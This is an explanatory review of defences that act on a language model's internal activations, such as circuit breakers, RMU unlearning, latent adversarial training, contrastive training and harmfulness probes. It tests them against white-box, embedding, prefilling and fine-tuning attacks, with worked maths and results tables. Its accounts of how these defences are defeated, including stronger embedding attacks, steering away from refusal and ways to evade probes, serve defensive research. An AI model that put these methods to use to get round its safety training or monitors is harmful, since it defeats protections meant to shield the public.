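# Jailbreak defences that act on a model's internal representations, under fine-tuning and white-box attack

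## What is a defence on internal representations, and what can an attacker with the weights do?

Developers train most large language models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past that training or the other safeguards around the model. The usual defence trains the model to give better answers. Defences on internal representations instead read or change the numbers that the model computes between receiving a question and answering it. Their inventors hoped they would stop jailbreaks that nobody had seen yet. An attacker who can inspect and retrain a copy of the model is harder to stop, which matters to every developer that publishes its models for download.

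### How a request passes through a model

Suppose someone types "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that many of these experiments use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer computes changes to the vectors and adds them in. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the token after that.

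A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text the model is given. Activations, also called internal representations, are the vectors at a given layer and token, and they change with the text.

Simple arithmetic is enough to find some of the information that activations carry. A researcher runs a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones through the model, records the activation at the same layer and position each time, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

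v = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless), scaled to length 1

The result, v, is a direction, meaning a line in activation space along which some property varies. The position of the door question's activation along this line gives a score for how similar it is to the harmful group. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed such directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

What the activations show depends on the token at which they are measured. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. So the activations for the door question can group with those of harmful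 requests at the first position and, a few tokens later, with those of requests the model will answer. Some jailbreaks produce this combination.

A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, would change if each number it depends on changed slightly. Training computes gradients for the weights and uses them to adjust the weights in small steps. Gradients interest attackers because they can also be computed for the input.

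Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Both attackers and defenders use LoRA, and Chua and colleagues install their defence with it.

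### Why refusal training leaves a way round

Refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. Either way, the training signal comes from the text of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared safety-trained models from two older families, Llama-2 and Gemma, with their counterparts that had no safety training. It found that the probabilities the models assigned to harmful answers differed mostly over the first few tokens.

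A chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends mostly on the short phrase that opens its reply. The Llama-2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a five-word apology. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making the refusal phrase likely and changing little else. Training doesn't penalise this shortcut, because people who write training examples do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that already refuses at once almost never generates the bad openings that reinforcement learning could punish.

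Safety training can fail when something changes the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues started the replies of safety-trained models with the first tokens of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to language models' tendency to continue whatever answer has begun, and suggests that the weakness is not limited to attacks on the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow in this sense.

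Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) started this line of defence with *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argued that training on outputs teaches a model to refuse but leaves its harmful internal states reachable. A question about opening a neighbour's locked door can be phrased in endless ways, such as a scene in a novel, a locksmith's exam, or pieces spread across several messages. But to write correct instructions, the model has to compute something about opening locks, and that computation should look much the same whatever the phrasing. A defence that acts on the internal state would therefore not need to anticipate the phrasing. Zou and colleagues call this approach "attack-agnostic".

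Chua and colleagues tested this premise with three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. At the end of the prompt, the three looked quite different in the model's representations. Persona prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, reworded requests did the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its answer, its representations under the persona and rewording attacks were in the same region as those for plain harmful answers. Under the code-disguised requests, they moved away from harmless text but into a separate region where both signals were weaker. The premise therefore holds fairly well for attacks that lead to ordinary harmful prose, and less well for attacks that change the form of the output.

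The argument also depends on the attacker controlling only the prompt. An attacker who can alter the internal state directly does not need to find a prompt that produces the desired state.

### Training, editing and reading

Some defences use training to change a model's activations, so the change is stored in the weights. Representation rerouting (Zou and colleagues) trains a model so that its activations on harmful content turn away from their original direction. Chua and colleagues train a model so that harmful text raises the harmfulness and refusal signals together, so an attack has to suppress both. The trained model runs as before, with no extra computation, and anyone who copies the weights also copies the defence.

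A developer can also leave the weights alone and edit the activations while the model runs. The standard edit, which Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, use in their experiments, is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the direction that separates refusals from compliance, and α the strength of the push. A positive α makes refusal more likely and a negative α makes compliance more likely, so an attacker can use the same method. Strong pushes also damage the model's other abilities. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes earlier work in which increasing α raised refusals but substantially lowered general knowledge scores. The paper's own method, which picks out the features that change when a request is placed inside a jailbreak prompt, avoided that loss on three of four models.

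Detectors leave the model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation by a learned vector and averages the results. If the score for the door question passes a threshold, the system can block the answer or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe that consulted a language model only in doubtful cases made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Google has put such probes into Gemini.

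Anthropic runs a similar system on Claude, with probes that score a reply while the model is still producing it (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computation and reports one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by testers. The company argues that internal states are harder to manipulate than outputs. However, Kramár and colleagues at Google say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The two systems and their tests differ, and neither result is much evidence about an attacker who holds the weights.

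Only the first kind of defence is relevant for a model that anyone can download. A probe or a run-time edit is software that runs alongside the model, and a user who runs the weights on their own machine can leave it out.

### Who is attacking, and with what

The weakest attacker can only send prompts. Chua and colleagues designed their defence for this attacker, which is also the kind that closed commercial models mostly face. Such attacks still work, but the effort they take varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, but the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed fortyfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the effort in dollars. In July, finding a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58. FAR.AI's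 testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the customer can then use the altered model without seeing its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The company can still inspect the examples and put a filter around the altered model.

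White-box access, meaning possession of the weights, removes both checks. An attacker can compute gradients with respect to the input and use them to search for a prompt that breaks the defence. An embedding attack goes further and optimises the continuous vectors fed to the first layer, which need not correspond to any words. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat model. That is fair for a closed model, whose customers cannot submit vectors, but any competent user can run the attack on a downloaded model.

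The strongest attacker tampers with the model, either by changing its activations as it runs or by changing its weights through fine-tuning or direct editing. They can then leave the prompt unchanged, because they have altered how the model processes it.

| Attacker | Write prompts | Train the model on chosen examples | Optimise inputs with gradients | Edit activations or weights directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
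| Prompts only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes, through the company | No | No |
| Gradient-guided inputs | Yes | Leaves the model unchanged | Yes | Leaves the model unchanged |
| Tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows describe types of experiment more than types of attacker. Anyone with the weights can do everything in the table, and will presumably choose whatever is easiest. Researchers test the two separately because a defence can withstand optimised inputs and still fail under fine-tuning.

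Tampering tests are useful for closed models too, because a developer who tests only with prompts is likely to underestimate what a model can still do. Che and colleagues attacked 65 models whose makers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks.

### Suppressing a capability and removing it

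Refusal training suppresses a capability. The knowledge remains in the weights, and the training controls when the model outputs it. A model that refuses to explain how to open a door may therefore still be able to explain it. If the knowledge had been removed, even a fully cooperative model could not give a correct answer. Developers attempt removal by keeping the material out of the training data or by unlearning, which is training meant to take a body of knowledge out of a finished model.

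A model that has lost dangerous knowledge and one that only withholds it can look identical from the outside, since neither gives a useful answer. Tampering with the weights can reveal the difference. If a few steps of fine-tuning bring the knowledge back, and the fine-tuning examples did not contain it, then the model had it all along. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) bases its measurements on this idea. It estimates how dangerous a model is before and after its safeguards are stripped, and calls the difference the safety gap.

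### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends on which requests the researchers chose and on who judged the answers. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests with GPT-4 as the judge, while Nguyen and colleagues used other lists and a judge called LlamaGuard, so a rate of 20% in one paper is not the same as 20% in another. A StrongREJECT score is finer. A grading model rates each response from 0 to 1 by how fully it complies with the harmful request, so that a vague half-answer counts for less than a detailed one. (StrongREJECT is also the name of the accompanying list of requests, and some papers report a plain success rate on that list.)

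WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 0.25; Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.70. Models rarely refuse the questions because they are fairly harmless in themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues also read the probability that the model gives to each of the four letters, so they can measure its knowledge even if it would refuse to answer. They then multiply this accuracy by the rate at which the model complies with openly dangerous requests. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 that complies with 10% of these requests would score 0.07. If tampering raised compliance to 95% and left the knowledge intact, the score would be about 0.67.

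An attack that removes a model's refusals can also damage its abilities, and an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to every request but answers incorrectly. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Papers on attacks therefore usually report a general test score alongside the success rate, most often from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects.

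Defences also need to be checked for lost usefulness, because a model can become safe by losing its general abilities. One of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score to 0.25, the level of random guessing, but also lowered its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method scored 0.17 on their unlearning measure, which subtracts lost usefulness from lost hazardous knowledge and has an ideal value of 1. Refusing too much is a milder form of the same failure. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer refusals, the success rate on StrongREJECT requests fell from 65.5% to 1.2%, but the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model refused rose from 6.0% to 34.4%.

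## How do circuit breakers and related defences work?

In June 2024 Zou and colleagues introduced the term "circuit breakers" for defences that interrupt a model while it is producing harmful text. Their main method, representation rerouting, retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text point in a different direction than before. The model then tends to produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer. Later researchers have modified this method, which grew out of an unlearning technique called RMU. Latent adversarial training instead trains the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations.

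### Representation rerouting, step by step

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set holds harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples that closely resembled the requests in their test. The retain set holds text on which the model should not change, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses many harmful requests, they added examples of refusals to this set so that training would preserve that behaviour.

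Models that already refuse harmful requests are difficult to train this way. The defence has to change the activations that occur while a model writes a harmful answer, and a model that refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's locked door doesn't produce them. The solution was to add training examples that keep the harmful answer but omit the request. The model then has nothing to refuse, so it processes the instructions as plain text and produces the activations that the training needs to change. Adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3-8B from 5.8% to 2.5%.

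Training runs two copies of the model side by side. One copy is frozen and serves as a record of the original activations. The other starts out identical but has LoRA adapters, the small trainable additions described earlier, in all its linear layers from 0 to 20. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of text from each set and run both batches through both copies.
2. On the harmful text, compare the two copies' activations at layers 10 and 20. The rerouting loss is high if they point the same way.
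3. On the retain text, measure how far apart the two copies' activations are. This distance is the retain loss.
4. Multiply each loss by a coefficient, add the results, and adjust the adapters to make the total smaller.

The coefficients change as training goes on:

rerouting coefficient = α(1 − t/2T)

retain coefficient = αt/2T

Here t is the current step, T the total number of steps and α a constant. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used 150 steps and an α of 10, so the rerouting coefficient falls from about 10 to 5 and the retain coefficient rises from about 0 to 5. Training concentrates on disrupting harmful activations at first, then puts more weight on keeping everything else intact. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

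### The two losses

For harmful text, the loss depends only on the angle between the old activation h and the new activation h′:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The ReLU function replaces any negative number with zero.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of this model's 4,096, and the frozen copy's activation on the lock-opening instructions is (3, 4), which has length 5. If training has moved it to (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 5×5, gives a loss of 0.96, so the activation still points almost the same way. If training moves it to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss is 0. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), doesn't lower the loss further because ReLU turns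 the cosine of −1 into 0. Stretching the original (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the loss at 1 because the direction is unchanged.

For benign text, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two activations:

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖₂

The penalty for moving a benign activation from (3, 4) to (4, 3) is about 1.4, and for moving it to (4, −3) about 7.1. This penalty depends on length as well as direction, so stretching (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives 5.

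The rerouting loss does not specify where harmful activations should go. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a great many directions are at right angles to the original, and any of them satisfies the loss. The later layers then receive vectors unlike those they usually process, which is probably why the text becomes incoherent. Zou and colleagues suggest steering the activations towards a refusal or the token that ends a reply, but they left this for future work.

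They also compared activations in the trained Llama-3-8B with those in the original model when the reply already began with the start of some harmful instructions. At layer 5, below the layers they had targeted, the activations had barely changed. From layer 10 onwards they differed sharply, even before the model had generated a token of its own. The activation vectors were also much longer, although neither loss rewards this on harmful text. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, disguising the spelling of one word delayed the change until the model had begun to write. Under attack, a model with this defence commonly starts a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text.

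### What the first tests found

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, under ten conditions. A language model judged the answers, and they checked its judgements by hand. Some attacks changed only the prompt. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, while GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to it. Prefilling starts the model's reply with a compliant phrase. The two attacks that acted most directly on the model's internals were an embedding attack and one that edited activations along a direction associated with refusal.

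| Condition | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, success rate | With representation rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Editing activations | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The model's other abilities hardly changed. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following marked out of 10, went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 68.8 to 68.3. The clearest cost was in refusals. On 500 non-toxic requests from real users, the share that the model refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. (Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of them.)

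The best support for the claim that the method does not depend on the attack is a comparison on Mistral-7B. An earlier project, which shared several authors with the circuit-breaker paper, had trained a version of that model, R2D2, against GCG. R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than representation rerouting did, with attack success rates of 7.8% and 11.2% respectively. Prefilling, which neither defence had trained on, succeeded 46.9% of the time against R2D2 and 4.9% against rerouting. R2D2 also lost far more conversational ability, scoring 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.53 for the rerouted model and 7.60 for the original. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers had used some HarmBench attack examples to help choose their training settings.

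Circuit breakers don't require the developer to foresee the jailbreak, but their protection depends heavily on which harms the developer includes in training. The developer therefore needs a fairly good list of the things the model should never write. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model was well protected in its own category. Protection in the other categories varied, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime.

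The same training reduced compliance with harmful requests in a model that accepts images and in a model that calls software tools. When attacked with images optimised to make it comply, the image model complied with 14.3% of harmful requests after the training, down from 91.0%. When forced to begin its reply with a tool call, the tool-calling model complied with 14%, down from 82%.

Zou and colleagues state two limits. The defence covers only content that a model should never produce, so it does nothing against an attack that makes an image classifier choose the wrong label. They also designed it for single exchanges, not long conversations. A larger gap is that neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attack that fine-tunes the defended model, even though Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. The results are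 good evidence for the weaker claim that the attacks they tried seldom elicited such output, and even the result for embedding attacks did not hold up against later versions.

### Watching for harmful activations instead of moving them

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and using a probe to stop harmful replies. They trained the probes on the same two sets of text to tell harmful activations from benign ones. A probe scored every token as the model wrote its reply, and if any token looked harmful, the system replaced the reply with a refusal. They tested a linear probe and a small neural network with two hidden layers. They set the thresholds so that the probes stopped about as many harmless conversations as the rerouted model did.

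Across five conditions on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with ordinary refusal training, 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the neural network and 3.1% with representation rerouting. The gap was smaller on Mistral-7B, where the embedding attack succeeded 13.0% of the time against the neural network and 15.7% against rerouting.

These numbers probably overstate how well the probes work. The attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to fool them, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for an input that produces both a harmful answer and a low probe score. The researchers acknowledge this, and attribute the probes' success largely to checking every token, not just the prompt.

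### RMU, the unlearning method behind it

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It comes from the work that produced the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Like representation rerouting, RMU compares a trained copy with a frozen one and adds two losses together:

loss = ‖h′(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(benign) − h(benign)‖²

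Here u is a random vector of length 1, chosen before training and kept fixed, and c is a number that scales it up. The first half moves activations on hazardous text towards a single arbitrary point, c times u. The second half keeps benign activations where they were. If u were (0.8, 0.6) and c were 20, RMU would try to move every hazardous activation to (16, 12), whatever the text was about.

The method's name and details vary between versions of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The conference version calls it RMU. Another version calls it CUT and uses a more meaningful direction. It runs two prompts through the model, one describing it as a novice in the subject and one as an expert, and moves hazardous activations along the difference between the activations the two prompts produce.

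With the novice-and-expert version, Li and colleagues lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes trained to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also ran GCG on a larger model, Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. GCG got answers from the original model within 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The difference is large, but two questions are too few to establish much.

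The unlearning was less precise than the overall MMLU score suggests. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, a 2025 paper on this family of methods, found a related problem in which one word from the hazardous material could make a model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. The paper compares such words to backdoor triggers, which are particular inputs that set off a hidden behaviour.

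RMU is also hard to tune. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024) found that the first half of the loss fails to converge when the activations are already longer than the target c·u, which makes the method weaker in middle and late layers. Zou and colleagues had similar trouble with RMU's loss on Llama-3-8B, and they preferred their cosine loss partly because it has no target length to set. RMU remains a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its own unlearning method with RMU and reports that the new method scores lower on hazardous questions and slightly higher on general ones.

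### Training against an attacker inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training finds inputs that make a model fail and trains it to handle them. Latent adversarial training does the same with activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the goal as two nested optimisations:

minimise over the weights: Σ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the maximum taken over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

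The function f represents the layers up to a chosen point, and g represents the layers after it. For each training example x, the inner optimisation searches for the small change δ to the activations, limited by ε, that most increases L, the model's error on the desired output y. The outer optimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired output despite the change. Training alternates between the two optimisations.

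Researchers work on activations because there are too many possible prompts to search. A model's internal layers represent ideas more compactly, so it may be easier to find a harmful internal state than the words that lead to it. Some of the states covered in training may not correspond to any real prompt. Casper and colleagues accept this. They perturb activations during training so that the model will cope better with prompts nobody has thought of, and they say explicitly that they are not defending against an attacker who can change activations.

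Their evidence on language models was mixed, and they did not test jailbreaks. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, then trained it further on clean examples without the triggers. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than perturbing the input embeddings on one dataset, but worse on another. With some settings, each method entrenched the backdoors.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner attacker a specific goal. They paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. With the door question, the inner optimisation changes the activations on the request to make the lock-opening instructions as likely as possible, and the outer optimisation trains the model to refuse anyway. They applied the changes at four layers spread through the network, with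 a separate size limit at each layer. A model trained this way should give a readable refusal, whereas a rerouted model tends to produce incoherent text.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prefilling attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time before further training, 13.5% after extra refusal training, and 6.8% when Sheshadri and colleagues added adversarial training on both embeddings and internal layers. For GCG the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The two kinds of adversarial training were added together, so the effect of the internal layers can't be separated out. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, a larger loss than Zou and colleagues reported for rerouting on the same model. The training took about nine times the computation of refusal training alone, compared with more than 6,500 times for R2D2's method. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that presented a dangerous question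 as schoolwork.

### Giving harmful activations somewhere to go

Representation rerouting moves each harmful activation away from its original direction but doesn't require it to end up far from benign ones. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) adds that requirement. Contrastive learning trains a model to place representations of similar inputs close together and those of different inputs far apart. Here, the training is meant to move harmful activations away from both their original positions and benign activations, group them together, and keep benign activations in place.

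The method uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances. For harmful text it is:

harmful loss = ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

The point p is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch, d is a distance and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the new activation is closer to p than to its old position by at least m. In the earlier example, training moved (3, 4) to (4, −3), where the rerouting loss was zero. Suppose p is (4, −5) and the margin is 10. With straight-line distance, the triplet loss is 2 − 7.1 + 10, or about 4.9, so training would keep pushing the activation away from its old position. A matching loss for benign text keeps its activations near their old positions and away from the harmful group, and another term keeps the model's output probabilities on benign text close to the original's.

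Simko and colleagues also borrowed from latent adversarial training. In one version, they inserted a small attack module at a random layer and trained it to make the model give harmful answers. Activations produced under this attack made up 30% of the harmful examples, so the defence was also trained on cases that plain harmful requests would not have produced.

Simko and colleagues then ran embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B with six settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. By the StrongREJECT judge, the attack succeeded on 90% of requests with the original model, 29% with circuit breakers and 5% with the full contrastive defence. By the HarmBench judge, it succeeded on 90% with circuit breakers and 76% with the contrastive defence. They attribute the difference to the HarmBench judge's tendency to count a reply as harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is nonsense.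 This is a particular problem for defences that make the model break down partway through an answer, and it makes the 5% figure hard to rely on. But circuit breakers did much worse on either judge than the 9.6% in the original tests, which suggests that the first embedding attack was fairly weak.

The contrastive defence kept nearly all of the model's general ability. It protected Mistral-7B less well than Llama-3-8B, and the researchers warn that more attempts or different settings could still produce high attack success rates.

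### Which attacker each defence was built for

| Defence | What it does to activations | Intended result on harmful requests | Attacker its designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Turns harmful ones away from their original direction | Generation breaks down | Anyone using an unfamiliar jailbreak; tests included embedding and activation attacks |
| RMU | Moves hazardous ones towards one random point | The model lacks the knowledge | Users of a closed model, including those who fine-tune it through the provider |
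| Latent adversarial training | Disturbs them during training | Normal or safe behaviour despite the disturbance | Users with unforeseen prompts or backdoor triggers |
| Contrastive training | Gathers harmful ones together, away from benign ones | A uniform reply or a breakdown | Attackers who optimise text or embeddings |
| Harmfulness probe | Reads them and leaves them unchanged | The system stops the reply | Attackers who do not know about the probe |

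None of these defences was originally designed to stop an attacker who downloads the weights and retrains the model. Li and colleagues come closest to discussing that case, but they acknowledge that their method does not prevent an open model from relearning the hazardous material. Their proposal suits a closed model better, because the company can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before the customer can use it. The developer cannot do this to copies that others have downloaded.

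Sheshadri and colleagues took models trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned them up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model's score and the original's, compared with 59.9% when the unlearning included latent adversarial training. Other researchers designed methods such as RepNoise and TAR specifically to resist fine-tuning.

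## Do they hold when an attacker optimises against them with full access?

These defences mostly fail against an attacker who optimises against them with full access. In June 2024 Zou and colleagues reported that an embedding attack succeeded on 9.6% of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. A month later two other researchers improved the attack and got harmful answers to every request. Detectors that read activations have a similar history. One stopped every attack in its designers' reported tests, but outside researchers later got past it on about half of their requests. Some newer detectors have done better, but mainly in their own designers' tests.

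### Why vectors are easier to optimise than words

An attacker who searches for words has to choose from a fixed list of tokens. Llama-3's list has about 128,000, which gives roughly 10¹⁰² possible strings of 20 tokens. Gradients are of limited help in this search because they predict the effect of small changes to the numbers in a token's vector, whereas replacing a token changes all of those numbers at once, often by a lot. GCG, the text attack described earlier, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on a batch of them and keeps whichever works best.

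In an embedding attack, the attacker adjusts the input vectors directly, and they don't have to correspond to tokens. Twenty positions in Llama-3-8B give the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust. The attacker can compute the gradient, move all of them a little in the direction that makes the desired answer more likely, and repeat.

Suppose each embedding vector had two numbers and the vocabulary had three tokens, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If the input most likely to produce a harmful answer were (0.7, 0.6), an embedding attack could reach it in small steps. A text attack would have to use a token such as (1, 0), which might be too far away to work.

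The model converts every text prompt into a series of vectors, so an attacker who can choose those vectors directly can use any input that a text attacker can, and many more. The best possible embedding attack therefore can't be weaker than the best possible text attack. If an embedding attack does worse than a text attack in an experiment, the search for embeddings probably went wrong.

### When a failed attack looks like a strong defence

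A failed attack shows only that one particular search did not find a harmful input, which may still exist. The search may have used the wrong step size, started in a bad place, or optimised for something slightly different from a harmful answer.

A defence can also make harmful inputs harder to find without removing them. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, where attackers use gradients to find tiny changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it. Some defences rounded or randomised the picture first, which made the gradients zero or misleading, so the standard attacks failed. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, which is level at almost every point, so the gradient there doesn't show which way is down. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem obfuscated gradients and showed that attacks designed to work around it defeated most of the defences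 that had relied on it.

*Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs to classifiers, warns that a defence may look robust when attacks cannot optimise through it, and that a detector can seem effective until the attacker includes its score in the search. It recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that nobody takes the failure of a weak attack as evidence that the detector is strong.

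### A better embedding attack on circuit breakers

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that the original attack succeeded only 9.6% of the time because it was weak. Earlier work in other areas had found that an attack with unlimited freedom over continuous inputs should succeed every time, though they acknowledged that this might not carry over directly to language models.

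They made three changes. They replaced the optimisation method, because the original was very sensitive to its step size. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of filler characters, because the models had been producing the intended opening and then continuing with filler. They collected 20 answers to each request during the search, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

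| Attack | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the clearest evidence against the original result. With the first two changes, the success rate rose to more than half, even though the changes added no computation and the researchers did not tune their settings.

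The 100% success rate is harder to interpret. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, 20 answers would be enough to succeed on about 99% of requests, though the real answers came from a single search and so were not independent. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the test can't show whether circuit breakers slow an attacker down. To tell, we would need to know how much searching the attack required on each model.

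Schwinn and Geisler scored answers with the HarmBench judge, which sometimes counts nonsense as harmful, but they also checked a sample by hand. Among 20 random answers they found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, and among 20 that it had called harmless they found three that were actually harmful. These results are reassuring, but the samples are small.

Allowing 20 answers is fair for an attacker who has the weights, because they can run the model as often as they like and keep the best result. It is more generous if the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. Like Zou and colleagues, Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks unrealistic against closed models. They see these attacks as mostly relevant to open models, and suggest using them as a sanity check on any defence that appears to resist unlimited changes to its input.

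### Attacks that produce ordinary text

Another group of outside researchers tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B a few days after its release. They looked for jailbreak prompts, which an attacker could use without access to the embeddings.

Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the reply begin with a particular compliant phrase. The testers found the model more vulnerable when they aimed for a different phrase, and the fourth one they tried worked. They called this a moderate weakness. The evidence is thin because they chose the phrase by trial and error on a single request and reported the result on that same request.

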